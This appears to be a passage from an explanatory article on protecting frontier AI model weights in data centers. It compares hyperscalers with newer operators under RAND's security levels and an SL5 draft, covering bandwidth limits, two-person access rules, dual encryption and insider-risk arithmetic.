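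Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. The draft does not set a limit, but as an illustration, sending out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days at one megabyte per second and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. A model's text answers are far smaller than its weights, so some useful work could continue. The limit would hold even if a thief controlled every computer inside, as long as he could not alter the limiting hardware or carry out a drive. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this kind of control. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

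The rules for people are equally strict. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter the secure area unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Outside repair workers need a continuous escort. A lab with a dedicated building could apply these rules to everyone who works there. In a building that also serves email and advertising, the same rules would slow hundreds of repairs that have nothing to do with AI.

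A hyperscaler could set aside a building and do the same, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes its fleet efficient. The draft confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, and Meta's scheduler moves jobs between regions, so both companies would need to change how they work. A single very large campus such as Hyperion or Colossus 2 would suit the design better.

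### What a new operator has to build

Google already has firmware checks, a staff approval system and years of experience of what goes wrong with them. A new operator has to buy or build all of this while also trying to open the site on time.

At SL1, RAND advises organisations with modest security teams to rely on established products, because homemade ones are more likely to introduce weaknesses than to remove them. A lab that keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets the SL2 requirement for a guarded data center, whereas a lab with its own building has to arrange the guards and entry controls itself. RAND thinks that labs are justified in doing more of their own engineering from SL3 up, and that extremely well-resourced organisations gain most from it. Anthropic and OpenAI can now afford this work, but it is harder to judge whether the companies that operate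 sites for them are equally capable of it.

In theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, an analyst who audits "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, warns of significant security gaps in their systems. He calls for clear responsibility for each part of the operation and for access to security fixes before the flaws become public. His warning is about the sector in general and is not a finding about Fluidstack, but it fits the incentives of a business whose customers, he stresses, want capacity as fast as possible.

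New operators also lack an established standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation concluded that the common security standards were not designed for a training site with one owner and one user. Labs and operators have to treat such a site like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. NIST's guidance was still an initial public draft in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Google and Meta face the same gap, but they can fall back on controls they have already used on large fleets.

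A lab that builds a new site can specify radio shielding and separate management networks before construction begins, which IAPS considers simpler and cheaper than adding such features later. It can also hire people who have done the work before. Contributors to the SL5 draft include security chiefs from OpenAI and Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and former security leaders from Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, though contributing does not imply endorsing every requirement.

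The difference in maturity can outweigh the difference in headcount, so a lab cannot choose the safer arrangement by counting people alone. In the earlier example, everyone had a 0.1% chance of being the weak point. If a hyperscaler's vetting, secure laptops and monitoring reduced that to 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure among 2,500 people would fall from 92% to 22%. If a hurried new operator had weaker vetting and its staff were easier to hack, so that each person's chance was 1%, the chance of at least one failure among 100 people would rise from 9.5% to 63%. These odds are invented too, and real differences between operators may be much smaller.

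### When adding people makes the weights safer

Some of the best security measures enlarge the footprint. If one trusted administrator can copy the weights alone, the risk under the original odds is 0.1%. If the lab instead gives ten people access and requires any two of them to act together, the risk falls to about 0.0045%, even though the lab now has ten people to trust. The lab also has cover when the first administrator is ill.

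The same is true of equipment. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices, from different manufacturers, on every network link between secure sites. A second manufacturer adds its engineers, factory and firmware to the list of things that could be faulty. But an attacker has to defeat both devices to read the traffic, so a secret flaw in one is not enough. RAND applies this idea to the whole system, asking for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer needs its own software and people to maintain it.

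RAND also recommends that a lab at SL3 hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, with access to their design and code. The team learns a great deal that would help a thief, but the lab accepts this risk because the team may find flaws that its own engineers missed. A lab that refused all such help would have a smaller footprint but might never learn of those flaws.

An additional person or part makes the weights less secure if it gives an attacker another route to them, and more secure if it puts another obstacle on an existing route. A cloud provider's 500 administrators are 500 more routes if each can read the machines' memory. The second encryption device is an obstacle. Fluidstack's technicians could be either, depending on what they can do alone and whether anyone at Anthropic would notice.

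RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure, which lets a security team see what is happening and respond, is important. In the near term, this gives Google an advantage and Meta probably a smaller one. For defence against the most capable states, both RAND's SL5 and the SL5 draft favour a kind of isolated system that neither company is known to have built.

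Even if a site were built to the draft, outsiders would have little evidence that it was secure, because the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They also doubt that a private company can, without the government's help, vet staff well enough to stop a determined state. If Anthropic took over Fluidstack's work, it would have one fewer organisation to trust, but it would hire and supervise the technicians and certify the result itself, as Google and Meta do now.
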